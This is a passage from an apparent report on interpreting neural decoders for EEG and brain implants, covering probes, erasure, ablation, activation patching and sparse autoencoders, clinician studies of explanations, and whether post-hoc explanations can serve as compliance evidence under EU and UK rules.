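To build a probe, a researcher follows four steps:

1. Freeze the decoder so that its weights can't change.
2. Run many recordings through it and store one layer's activity, a list of numbers h, for each.
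3. Train a small model to predict the property z from h.
4. Test the small model on people it hasn't seen.

The small model is usually linear, ẑ = w·h + c. For a numerical property such as age, a common score is

R² = 1 − Σ(z − ẑ)² / Σ(z − z̄)²

where z̄ is the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For eye movement or sleep stage, the researcher trains a classifier instead and measures its accuracy. Testing on new people matters because two recordings of the same person resemble each other. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) therefore groups recordings by person wherever a data set identifies its patients.

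Probes can recover a lot of information from EEG models. In *STST-JEPA* (2026), a probe distinguished male from female participants with a balanced accuracy of 0.891, and eyes open from eyes closed with 0.863, where guessing gives 0.5. Failed probes are harder to interpret. In *NeuroAtlas* (2026), the ages a probe predicted from LaBraM correlated with true ages at 0.80 in one data set and 0.26 in another. The results also depended partly on how strongly the researchers regularized the probe. A maker therefore can't show that a decoder doesn't encode age by reporting that one probe failed to find it.

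A probe may succeed even if the decoder has learned nothing relevant. LaBraM describes each second of each channel with 200 numbers, and a linear probe with 200 inputs can usually fit any labels for 150 recordings perfectly, even labels assigned by coin toss. As a control task, researchers therefore train the same probe on labels that carry no information, such as the real ages shuffled among the recordings. If the probe scores 0.75 on new people with real ages and 0.05 with shuffled ones, the layer very probably contains information about age. Another control is to probe an untrained network with random weights. If that probe works equally well, the information was already easy to read from the recording, and the decoder needn't have learned anything about age.

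### Present but not used

Suppose the drowsiness headband's last layer has two units. One, h₁, tracks the slow rhythm, and the other, h₂, tracks the driver's age, both in standard deviations from the average. The output is

F = 2h₁ + 0h₂ − 3.5

and the headband flags drowsiness when F is above zero. For a driver of average age with a strong rhythm, h is (2, 0) and F is 0.5, so the headband flags the driver. A probe can read age from h₂ without error. But h₂ has a weight of zero, so F would be 0.5 whatever value h₂ had.

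In a deep network nobody can simply look up that zero, so researchers have to test for it. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) did so for three foundation models, five clinical tasks and 63 features that EEG specialists already use, such as the power of a rhythm. That makes 945 combinations. For each one, the researchers found the layer where a probe read the feature best. If the probe clearly beat its controls, they erased the feature from that layer and let the rest of the network finish the computation. For a feature with a single value, erasing means finding the direction u (of length 1) in which the layer's activity varies with the feature and removing whatever lies along it:

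h′ = h − (u·h)u, with h measured from its average

Probes could decode the feature in 89.6% of the combinations, but erasing it reliably lowered performance in only 68.6%. In the other 21.1%, the information was present but the model's performance apparently didn't depend on it. A maker who assumed from the probes alone that performance depended on every feature they detected would have been wrong about nearly one in four.

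Even the 68.6% may be too high, because erasing one property can damage another that is correlated with it. Suppose older drivers tend to have stronger slow rhythms, with a correlation of 0.5 between h₁ and age. The activity then varies with age along the direction (1, 2), and erasing that direction changes the driver's activity from (2, 0) to (1.6, −0.8). F falls from 0.5 to −0.3 and the flag disappears, although the decoder gives the age unit no weight and the driver is average in age. The researchers used a simplified version of an erasure method called LEACE. The full version accounts for correlations between units and would leave this driver's activity unchanged, but it would still weaken the slow rhythm of a driver older than average.

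Some of the erasures also seem to have broken the model instead of removing one piece of information. On a task of classifying seizure types, erasing any one of six features lowered LaBraM's score by the same 0.529, from 0.700 to about 0.17. That is below the 0.398 scored by a simple classifier trained on random numbers. On seizure detection, all 63 features met the test's criterion for being used by LaBraM, so the test seems too easy to pass.

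The researchers then trained a simple classifier on only the features that had passed. On average it recovered 79% of the foundation models' advantage over random numbers. For stress it recovered only 56%, so explaining a stress prediction with these features could leave out much of what makes the model accurate. For depression the simple classifier did about as well as the foundation model CBraMod (0.985 against 0.987). This gives a maker a reason to sell the simple classifier instead, although it doesn't prove that CBraMod works the same way.

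### Ablation

Ablation is a cruder intervention than erasure. An engineer multiplies a layer's activity by a mask of ones and zeros and runs the rest of the network:

h̃ᵢ = mᵢhᵢ, with mᵢ = 0 for the units to remove and 1 for the others

Lawhern and colleagues did this when they deleted filters from EEGNet. Ablation can disprove an appealing explanation. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) examined a model of gene activity in single cells and identified the attention heads (separate sets of attention weights within a layer) that best matched known gene regulation. Switching off the top five had no effect on the model's score. Disabling part of a randomly chosen layer lowered it slightly, so the score could detect damage.

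A lack of effect can also mean that the network has a backup. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that engineers can remove most attention heads from a language model without catastrophic loss. Results are also hard to interpret when every ablation has an effect. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra ran 392 single-feature ablations on a time-series forecasting model, and every one made the forecasts worse. Mishra concludes that all of these features are causally relevant. They may well be, but if every feature passes, a reader also needs to know how much an arbitrary change of the same size would worsen the forecasts.

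### Copying activity from another trial

Setting units to zero can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Activation patching instead copies real activity from another trial, called the donor. Suppose the headband computes h = (0.5, 1) for an alert, older driver. Copying that h₁ into the flagged trial gives F = 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5, and the flag disappears. Copying h₂ leaves F at 0.5. This shows that the flag depended on h₁ and not on h₂, at least relative to that donor. A different donor could give a different result, just as a different baseline can change an attribution.

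Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders*, applied patching to recordings from electrodes deep in one person's brain. The participant spoke, mimed and imagined the same 100 Mandarin sentences, twice each. The decoder turns brain activity into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each sound frequency is over time. The researchers ran a spoken trial through a decoder trained on mimed speech, for example, and copied a set S of units into its processing of the mimed version. They measured

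ΔPCC(S) = PCC(patched output, true spectrogram) − PCC(original output, true spectrogram)

where PCC is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Copying a single unit changed the correlation by only about 0.0001 on average. Copying a small group of the best units from spoken trials improved the decoding of mimed and imagined speech, while copying larger groups made it worse again. The researchers apparently ranked the units and tested the groups on the same sentences, so part of the improvement may come from that selection.

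Their results for individual sentences are more relevant to a disputed prediction. For each of the 200 trials, they found the unit that helped most when copied. The results were most consistent when they copied spoken activity into a late layer for mimed speech. Even then, 69 different units came first at least once, and the five most frequent covered only 35% of the trials. An engineer who identified the key unit for one sentence would usually have to start again for the next. Because the effects are so small, chance may also decide which unit comes first.

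Patching can also produce a large effect that means very little. Maghsoudi and Mishra (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes*, copied a whole layer from spoken trials into imagined ones, and the correlation rose from 0.725 to 0.954. They concluded that imagined speech is harder to decode mainly because of how the decoder organises information, rather than the quality of the brain signal. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the later layers receive only the copied activity. The output is therefore what the spoken trial would have produced, whatever the imagined recording contained. Mimed speech accordingly reached exactly the same 0.954. It is unclear why this exceeds the 0.752 they report for spoken speech itself.

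Their partial patches are more informative. They copied the activity of 16 of the 64 units in an early layer from the matching spoken trial and filled the other 48 with activity from a randomly chosen trial. The correlation was 0.666 with the 16 units that earlier tests had singled out and 0.564 with a random block of 16. In this test, both the recording of the right sentence and the choice of units mattered.

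### Splitting activity into features

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so knowing that it mattered may not explain much. A sparse autoencoder tries to split a layer's activity into more readable parts. It is a small network that learns to rebuild the activity a from a few entries in a large dictionary:

z = TopK(W₁a), â = W₂z + b

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is called a feature, and the corresponding column of W₂ is the pattern of activity it stands for. Training makes the rebuilt activity â as close to a as possible. For LaBraM's 200 numbers, a dictionary eight times as large has 1,600 features, of which 64 might be active at once.

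In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) trained such dictionaries on three foundation models that classify recordings as normal or abnormal, with data from 3,036 people. Replacing the original activity with the rebuilt version lowered the models' scores by at most 0.017, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some individual results could still have changed, so a maker would have to run a disputed recording both ways before using the features to explain its classification.

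To test a concept such as age, the researchers set the features most closely aligned with it to their average values in a comparison group. They then used probes to see what information remained. In the best cases, the probes could no longer detect age but could still detect signs of abnormality. In others, the intervention destroyed the whole representation, or age and abnormality were so entangled that removing one corrupted the other. Nobody could use the features of such a model to tell a patient how much of an "abnormal" result was due to age. The probes measured only what information remained, so the results don't show how the model's own classification changed.

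The researchers trained another small network to translate activity back into the strength of each EEG frequency. It explained 77% to 82% of the variation in strength but couldn't recover phase, which is how the waves line up in time. The sharp outline of an epileptic spike depends on phase, so the translation loses the detail a neurologist would probably most want to see. About three quarters of the abnormal recordings contained epileptic discharges.

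*Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer decoder called POYO+, which predicts what a mouse is seeing from images of active neurons in its visual cortex. The researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 192 features just before the final layer. Accuracy at recognising the direction of moving stripes fell from about 45% to just over 40%, where chance is 12.5%. The last step is linear, so an engineer can calculate exactly how much each feature contributes to a score. This seems a promising design for a product, although the steps that produce the features remain as hard to trace as before.

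Removing the features tuned to one direction lowered accuracy mainly for that direction, which is good evidence that the decoder used them. Freeman and colleagues also removed features associated with one type of neuron. Accuracy at identifying that type fell from 0.73 to 0.56, while accuracy for another type hardly changed. This is weaker evidence, because POYO+ doesn't predict neuron types. The researchers identified the types with a probe, and they had used the same kind of probe to choose which features to remove.

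### Who names the features

Features come without names, so researchers usually name one by changing something in the recording and seeing whether the feature responds. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) showed in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* that this can easily mislead. They removed either the alpha rhythm (8–12 cycles per second) or, for comparison, an equally wide band at 30–34 cycles per second from EEG recordings, and measured the change in how often each feature became active. Across 27 combinations of model, data set and layer, removing alpha had on average 7.33 times the effect of removing the comparison band, which looks like strong evidence for "alpha features".

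But alpha is also a much stronger rhythm, so removing it changes the recording more. Cao and colleagues therefore weakened the larger edit in each trial until the two were equal. If D is the squared size of an edit, the fraction to apply is

λ = √(D of the smaller edit / D of the larger edit)

If D were 0.36 for alpha and 0.04 for the comparison band, the researchers would remove only a third of the alpha rhythm. After this correction, the average ratio fell from 7.33 to 1.42, and alpha no longer had the larger effect in 8 of the 27 combinations. In unedited recordings, the features that had seemed most responsive to alpha had an average correlation of −0.07 with its strength, so most were not simple alpha detectors. The researchers make no claim about whether the features affected any prediction.

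Edit size may also have distorted the erasure study's results. A random direction usually accounts for much less of a layer's activity than a direction that follows a strong rhythm, so erasing the random direction is a smaller edit and a weak control.

The features also depend on choices unrelated to the decoder. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six models that read heart recordings, repeating the training from different random starts. The average similarity between matched features from different runs was only 0.29 to 0.38, where 1 means identical, and 10% to 55% of features were never active. The runs agreed better on the space the features covered, with an overlap of 0.70 to 0.78. In *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2* (2026), the share of features that mixed several kinds of information fell steadily as the researchers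 enlarged the dictionary. Two engineers could therefore give different lists of features for the same prediction by the same decoder, and both lists could reconstruct the decoder's activity well.

### Testing one disputed prediction

To test whether a weaker rhythm would have changed the output, the maker can edit the recording without changing anything inside the network. Internal interventions are more useful for properties that can't be removed from a recording. Suppose the suspended train driver suspects that the headband treats older people as drowsier. No single electrode or moment contains the driver's age, but the maker could set the network's age-linked features to their average values and rerun the driver's trial. For comparison, it could then repeat the test with random sets of features, changing the activity by the same amount each time.

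The maker might find that changing the age features lowers the drowsiness score from 0.80 to 0.78, and that changing random features lowers it by about as much. This would test a causal claim about this prediction, which an attribution map can't do without a further test. The result would count against the driver's suspicion but wouldn't rule it out, because the features may not capture age fully and the decoder may get information about age in other ways. A sparse autoencoder also leaves out some of the layer's activity, and a prediction could depend on what is missing. The best one in the mouse study reproduced 88.5% of the variance. If the score had instead fallen to 0.40, the driver would have a much stronger case, although the maker could reply that the features also respond to slow rhythms.

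None of the brain-decoder studies described here reports such a test on a disputed prediction. They mostly report averages, but the same interventions would work on a single trial.

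## Studies with clinicians and users

A faithful explanation helps only if the recipient wants it, understands it and makes better decisions with it. Researchers have interviewed clinicians who use neurotechnology and tested an EEG classifier that provides explanations for its predictions. Most of the evidence on whether explanations improve decisions comes from other branches of medicine.

### What clinicians ask to know

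Schopp, Starke and Ienca (2025), in *Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology*, interviewed 20 clinicians about closed-loop devices, which read brain activity and adjust their stimulation in response. For example, an adaptive deep brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease might raise its current when its neural decoder detects a rhythm that accompanies stiffness.

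The researchers, at the Technical University of Munich, interviewed 13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists in Germany and Switzerland between August 2024 and January 2025. They found the clinicians through publications, hospital websites, a German register of stimulation centres and referrals. The interviews lasted 34 minutes on average, and the team grouped the answers into themes drawn from the transcripts.

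| What clinicians raised | Clinicians, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Concerns about the output, such as its safety and its benefit to patients | 11 |
| Little value in technical details, such as the type of algorithm or number of layers | 9 |
| Charts and statistics that summarise the training data | 9 |
| Clear safety limits on what the device can do | 7 |
| Whether the training data represent the full range of symptoms | 4 |
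| How the device turns its output into clinical action | 4 |
| Access to the raw data behind an output | 3 |
| How developers remove noise and artefacts from the input | 3 |
| Explanation tools, such as feature importance or counterfactuals | 3 |

Most of these requests have little to do with explaining a single prediction. A neurologist whose patient has an unusual form of tremor wants to know whether the developers trained the system on similar patients, and an attribution map can't show that. If a stimulator has a safety limit on its current that holds whatever the decoder outputs, an assessor can test the limit without knowing how the decoder works.

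The counts show how many people raised a topic in an open conversation, so they don't measure support for it. The three clinicians who mentioned explanation tools did so unprompted, and some of the other 17 might have welcomed such tools if they had tried them. The sample was also narrow, since only two of the 20 were women and all had published in the field.

One clinician's story suggests that knowing which inputs mattered can be more useful than the counts imply. In a project with a start-up, a hormone level was significant for an algorithm's prediction. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician recognised the hormone as a sign of a medication that only very sick patients received. The clinician could spot this confound because a hormone level has a medical meaning, which a voltage at one electrode usually lacks. Schopp and colleagues point out that in neurotechnology the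 input signals are opaque as well as the algorithm.

Clinicians may also want explanations more once they see a prediction they disagree with. The Munich interviewees had little experience of AI in closed-loop devices, which the researchers say may explain their limited interest. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of a tool that flags high-risk patients in HIV care, clinicians said they needed to know why the tool had flagged someone before they could decide what to do. They sought explanations only in some cases, apparently when the prediction differed from their own judgement.

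### Clinically meaningful explainability

The Munich group has turned its findings into a design proposal. In *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations should be "interpretable, actionable, and relevant within clinical reasoning". They claim that full technical transparency often overwhelms busy clinicians.

The claim is plausible, since nobody could use a table of 5,632 attributions at a bedside. But the interviews support it only indirectly. They recorded what clinicians expected to find useful and didn't test any explanation tool, so they can't show how much detail is too much. The proposal also lists feature importance among clinicians' priorities, although only three of the 20 brought up explanation tools.

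Its reference design, NeuroXplain, adds a dashboard to the Summit RC+S, an investigational brain stimulator made by Medtronic. The dashboard would show a clinician:

- the brain signals for a chosen period, with their times
- the patient's activity and symptoms, such as rigidity
- the current stimulation settings
- the recommended change, with its expected benefit, possible side effects and supporting evidence

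Clinicians would approve or reject each recommendation, and the system would record any disagreement. Patients would get a plain-language status display and could always switch the device off.

So far the dashboard is a mock-up with invented data, and the proposal reports no test with users. The example also avoids the hardest technical problem, because the device's existing detector is a linear classifier with eight inputs and needs no post-hoc explanation method. A deep decoder would need one, and the dashboard's explanations would be only as faithful as that method.

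A more serious objection is that an explanation designed to be useful may not describe what the model did. Schopp and colleagues say a good explanation for a recommended stimulation setting would specify which patient data informed the recommendation, show how similar settings had helped before, cite the literature, and set out the benefits and safety considerations. Only the first describes how the model reached its output. The rest would be equally true if the model had picked the setting at random. They help a doctor judge the recommendation, but they can't reveal that the decoder responded to a loose electrode.

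Under the proposal, validation studies should measure how faithfully explanations represent the model's logic, as well as how much they help users. However, it doesn't set a pass mark, and it handles conflicts between the two aims badly. An explanation fails ethically, under the proposal, if it is technically precise but undermines a clinician's confidence. By that standard, a faithful map showing that a movement decoder relied on eye movements would fail, even though it should lower the clinician's confidence.

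The feedback system carries a similar risk. Clinicians would label recommendations as "clinically plausible", "unclear" or "irrelevant", and the model would learn from those labels. This could train it to recommend what clinicians already expect, whether or not that is best for the patient. A safer design would split the screen into two parts. One would show what the decoder used, with the result of a faithfulness test, and the other would give the medical case for its recommendation.

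### Explaining with similar past cases

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested a different kind of explanation, in which a network shows similar recordings that experts have already labelled. The continuum is a proposed spectrum of seizures and seizure-like patterns in critically ill patients. The network, ProtoPMed-EEG, sorts each recording into seizure, one of four other harmful patterns, or "other".

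The network turns 50 seconds of EEG into a list of 1,275 numbers and compares this list with those of 45 stored recordings, called prototypes. Thirty prototypes represent a single class, and the other 15 lie between two classes. The comparison gives each prototype j a similarity sⱼ, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. The raw score for class k is then

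z(k) = Σ aⱼ(k) sⱼ, with the sum running over all 45 prototypes j

where aⱼ(k) is a learned weight that links prototype j to class k. In a published example, the first prototype on the screen has a similarity of 0.911 and a weight of 0.430, so it adds 0.392 to the score of the predicted class. The next two add 0.334 and 0.417. The screen shows only these three, although the other 42 also affect the result.

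This explanation is part of the model rather than post-hoc, and the researchers describe it as having perfect fidelity, which is true of the final sum. But a deep network computes the 1,275 numbers, so a reader can't tell whether it rated two recordings as similar because of wave height, wave spacing or a shared artefact. The researchers acknowledge in the study's preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), that clinicians have to infer the reason themselves.

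The design apparently did not reduce accuracy. The new network's average score across the classes was 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.89 for the black-box network it was built from. The new network used 50 seconds of EEG and the old one used only ten, which may account for the gain.

Eight people completed the reader study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. None was an EEG expert. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with help and once without, in random order. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. Every reader improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points. They took an average of 32 seconds per recording with help and 25 without.

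The improvement is large, but the study can't show that the explanations caused it. When the AI helped them, readers saw both a similar prototype and a bar chart of the network's predicted probabilities, and the chart alone might have produced the improvement. Readers' comments were mixed. One found the probabilities useful, while another thought the AI struggled most with finding comparable recordings. The researchers had also chosen recordings on which experts largely agreed, so the results may not apply to the ambiguous ones that clinicians find hardest.

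Some of the same researchers have since applied case-based explanations to the brief abnormal discharges that occur between seizures, in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2026). Isolating the effect of an explanation would require comparing readers who see only the prediction with readers who also see the explanation. No published EEG study seems to have done this.

### Better accuracy and misplaced trust

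An explanation can make users more accurate while also increasing their misplaced trust in a model. Suppose a seizure detector is right about 80 of 100 recordings. A nurse accepts 70% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong, and gives the opposite answer for the rest, so 56 + 6 = 62 of the nurse's answers are correct. If a reassuring explanation leads the nurse to accept 90% of the detector's answers, again whether they are right or wrong, 72 + 2 = 74 are correct. But the nurse also accepts 18 of the detector's 20 errors instead of 14, and is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The accuracies that Barnett and colleagues report combine right and wrong predictions, so they can't rule out this effect.

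*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) came closer to separating the effects of predictions and explanations. Clinicians estimated how far pregnancies had progressed, first without help, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations as well. Adding the explanations didn't significantly change how much they relied on the model or their reported trust in it. Their confidence rose across the stages, though this may partly reflect practice. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some estimates and less confident about others, which is consistent with their using the explanations to judge each case. The evidence would be stronger if their confidence had also fallen mainly where the model was wrong.

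Other studies have found clearer effects in both directions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, describes an experiment that deliberately mixed correct and incorrect recommendations. Clinicians who received explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. The review also identifies three studies, including this experiment, in which reliance on AI was associated with over-reliance or related biases, particularly when clinicians found the explanations very reassuring or were short of time. Explanations can therefore apparently help on average and still mislead some people.

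The quality of a prediction may matter more than its explanation. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) reviewed four commonly studied influences on clinicians, including explainability. The most consistent influences were whether the AI was correct and what clinicians already thought of AI. Incorrect advice lowered their performance, and clinicians who trust a system that is wrong often enough can do worse than they would without AI.

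The tasks in these studies used inputs that clinicians understand better than most of them understand raw brain signals. Misplaced trust could be worse in neurotechnology, because a clinician who can't read the signal is less likely to notice a wrong explanation. The Munich interviewees said they trusted systems whose recommendations matched their reasoning or "gut feeling". This habit would protect them from some errors, but not from errors they were about to make themselves.

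### People who use implants

A person who speaks or moves a cursor through an implant needs the output within a fraction of a second and can't study an explanation first. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) notes that asking the user to confirm a sentence can prevent an unwanted utterance but takes time and can interrupt a conversation. The review distinguishes control over whether speech is released from control over how it is expressed. During a conversation, a quick way to cancel or correct a sentence is probably more useful than any explanation of the decoder's mistake.

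An explanation could still help afterwards, especially if the same error keeps happening. The man with ALS in the study by Card and colleagues marked about 14,000 sentences as wrong. At one minute each, reading explanations for all of them would have taken more than 230 hours, so he would have needed a summary of recurring faults, with the option to examine a particular sentence. The most useful summary would include a next step, such as recalibrating the decoder or reducing the language model's influence.

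There is little direct evidence of what implant users want explained, so this is an inference from how such devices work. In *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* (2024), developers, whose views may differ from users', repeatedly stressed accuracy and reliability, partly because errors in a speech implant could affect its user's autonomy.

On 10 November 2026 the BCI Pioneers Coalition, a group led by people who have taken part in implant trials, published its recommendations for ethical research, *OUR BCI* (2026). The coalition developed them with academic researchers over a year of online discussions, and hopes they will lead to a binding code of practice. Its summary of the 13 areas covered mentions information about trials, informed consent, compensation, the privacy of brain data and care after a trial ends, but not explanations of a decoder's output.

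The closest reported request is the coalition's call for participants to have access to their own brain data whenever they wish and to be free to share it with their doctors, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The Record reports that research agreements typically bar patients from accessing their data. A user who had the brain data recorded when the decoder produced a wrong sentence could ask an outside expert to investigate. The expert would also need the version of the decoder that produced the sentence, which a right to one's brain data might not cover.

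The recommendations concern research trials, in which participants often work closely with the people who built the device. Ian Burkhart, who founded the coalition, went to the laboratory two or three days a week during his trials. Someone in that position can ask an engineer what went wrong. People who use an implant at home, with no researcher present, may have a greater need for explanations from the device itself.

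## Post-hoc explanations as compliance evidence

A device's maker and its users normally both want it to work, but their interests may diverge after an accident. An auditor or a court's expert then has to rely largely on the maker's records. The value of a post-hoc explanation as evidence depends on which questions it can settle and how much freedom the maker had in producing it.

### A wrong command at night

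In this fictional case, a woman with ALS can no longer speak or move her arms. She types with an eye tracker by day, but it doesn't work in the dark, so at night she controls her motorised bed with an EEG headset. She imagines moving her left hand to raise the headrest, her right hand to lower it and her feet to call her carer. Every two seconds, a small convolutional network turns the signals from 22 electrodes into scores for these three commands and for "do nothing". The headset carries out any command that scores above 0.6. At 02:40 she tries to raise the headrest because she is short of breath, but the bed lowers it, and in the morning she asks the maker why.

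A careful maker could have these items on file:

- The software version and the exact weights, which the headset had updated three days earlier.
- The two seconds of raw signal, the settings that prepared it for the network, and the quality of each electrode's contact.
- The scores, which were 0.71 for "lower", 0.18 for "raise", 0.07 for "do nothing" and 0.04 for "call". In the maker's tests, commands that scored about 0.7 were correct about 70% of the time.
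- An attribution map of the raw score for "lower", made with integrated gradients and a baseline averaged from her recordings at rest. Ignoring signs, 41% of the attribution falls on two electrodes at her temples during one half-second.
- A rerun in which an engineer replaced that half-second at those two electrodes with signal from a quiet moment of the same night. The scores became 0.64 for "raise" and 0.21 for "lower". In 200 reruns with other patches of the same size, the score for "lower" never fell below 0.6.
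- A test of the attribution method. The maker added bursts of muscle activity to ordinary recordings and kept 500 in which the burst changed the command. The map ranked the burst highest in 410 of them.
- Her error record, which shows 60 wrong commands per thousand this month and 30 per thousand in her first month.

The signal at her temples was fast and irregular, as muscle activity usually is. The maker can therefore tell her that a burst of activity, probably from her jaw, made the bed go down, and that without it the headset would have raised the headrest. The evidence for this comes from the rerun, since the engineer used the map only to choose which patch to try first.

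| Item | Question it helps to settle | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Version and weights | Which decoder produced the command? | Whether that decoder was any good |
| Recording, settings and contact quality | Can an outsider reproduce the command? Was an electrode loose? | Why this signal led to "lower" |
| Scores and their calibration | How likely was the command to be right? | What caused the error |
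| Attribution map, with method and baseline | Where should an engineer look first? | Whether the command depended on that patch |
| Rerun without the burst | Would the command have been different? | Why the decoder reacts to such bursts |
| Test on planted bursts | How often do these maps find the cause? | Whether this particular map did |
| Error record | Is the headset getting worse for her? | What caused this error |

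None of these items shows why the decoder treats jaw tension as a command to lower the bed. To find out, the engineer would have to look at the user's calibration recordings. She may have clenched her jaw whenever she imagined moving her right hand.

The recording is the item a maker is most likely to lack, and without it nobody can produce the map or the rerun. Storage is a weak reason not to keep it, since 22 channels at 128 samples per second and two bytes per sample fill about half a gigabyte a day. Privacy is a stronger reason, because few people would want a company to keep every night of their brain activity. The headset could overwrite its recordings after a day unless the user or carer reports a problem. Schopp and colleagues would prefer continuous recording, with encryption and as little cloud storage as possible. They also want an audit mechanism that checks whether the data are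 valid when a sensor fails or the patient disturbs it, which would help rule out a loose electrode here.

Like the man with the speech implant, the woman probably can't invoke Article 86 of the AI Act, and the GDPR is unlikely to help her when the issue is a headrest. The maker would keep the file mainly for assessors, for authorities investigating an accident and for its own engineers.

### What regulators have said so far

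In the EU, harmonised standards should eventually let makers know in advance which items an assessor will accept, but most of these standards don't exist yet. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

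German government experts have been sceptical of post-hoc methods. The country's information security agency (BSI) wrote a white paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), for specialists helping to implement the AI Act. According to the paper's summary, the agency accepts that these methods are useful for research and for improving models, but considers their secure and reliable use in assessment procedures "questionable". Haufe, Wilming and colleagues at Germany's national metrology institute reach a similar conclusion in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024). They argue that the methods themselves need scrutiny, largely because of the suppressor problem described earlier.

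The MHRA, Britain's medical device regulator, has explored the question with companies and clinicians in its AI Airlock programme. According to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), Britain's 2002 device regulations do not mention explainability, and current guidance is vague about it. The British standard BS/AAMI 34971 is more specific. As summarised in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, the standard says an explainable system presents the important factors behind a decision in a way people can understand, where possible with a weight for each factor. If a system is too opaque for that, the maker should justify its use and reduce the resulting risks.

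The headset's maker could follow the second route without an attribution map. It could show that a traceable decoder made many more errors for people with ALS, and require a second command before the bed goes down at night. This seems more useful to the woman than a bar chart of electrode weights, although the chart would look more like an explanation.

Participants in the MHRA workshop warned against treating explainability as a compliance exercise, and noted that SHAP and LIME themselves need explaining. They also saw value in comparing several methods and in checking whether results seem plausible to clinicians. Both are weak checks for neural decoders, because related methods can share a flaw and an attribution map can look plausible even when the decoder relies on a confound. Neither of the MHRA's reports is formal policy.

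More recent British advice puts more emphasis on how devices perform in use. In September 2026, a national commission recommended a staged rollout of new AI tools in healthcare and continuous monitoring, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* reports that the commission also wants the public to have access to safety information. The government and the MHRA had yet to consider the recommendations at that point.

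### Interpreting an output and giving reasons for a decision

Two duties in the EU texts are easy to confuse. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act require a provider to help deployers interpret a system's output for as long as the system is in use. Article 86 and the GDPR require whoever makes a decision to explain it to the person affected when that person asks. A good manual could satisfy the first duty but not, by itself, the second, because it was written before the decision.

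Schnurr (2025) argues in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* that general information about a system's abilities, limits and risks will usually satisfy Article 13. In Schnurr's view, only severe risks in particular fields would justify requiring a post-hoc method or a traceable model, and guidelines for each field should identify those cases.

Providers could supply the general information in a "model card", a short standard description of a model's purpose, training data and test results. Schnurr proposes extending the card to cover the whole system and adding a list of changes with each new version. The headset's card could state that jaw tension sometimes triggers "lower", so that a carer who had read it could understand the next such error without a map.

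Schnurr's paper comes from a Brussels think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, and the project's supporters included two of the centre's members, Amazon and Microsoft. Such companies would benefit from this lighter reading of the law, but it isn't only an industry view. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) read an earlier draft of the Act in much the same way, although they are highly critical of post-hoc explanations.

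The table shows how far each kind of evidence would go towards meeting the main demands.

| Demand | Log | Attribution map | Probes and interventions | Performance tests | Plain description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (AI Act, Article 11) | Not enough | Optional | Optional | Necessary | Necessary |
| Record of events (Article 12) | Enough | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant |
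| Output that deployers can interpret (Articles 13 and 14) | Helpful | Helpful only if tested | Rarely helpful | Necessary | Necessary |
| The system's role in a decision (Article 86) | Helpful | Not enough | Useful for a specific suspicion | Not enough | Necessary, and perhaps enough |
| The procedure actually applied to a person's data (GDPR) | Necessary for checking | Not enough | Useful for a specific suspicion | Not enough | Necessary, with a checked account of the result |
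| Decisions that individuals, auditors and regulators can understand (Council of Europe draft) | For auditors | For auditors, if tested | For auditors | For regulators and auditors | For everyone |

An attribution map alone does not meet any of these demands, and it can weaken a provider's case for compliance. If the headset displayed a map after every error and the map highlighted the wrong place in 90 of 500 tests, it would regularly mislead the carer, which Article 14 arguably rules out. A provider that has not tested its map would do better not to display it.

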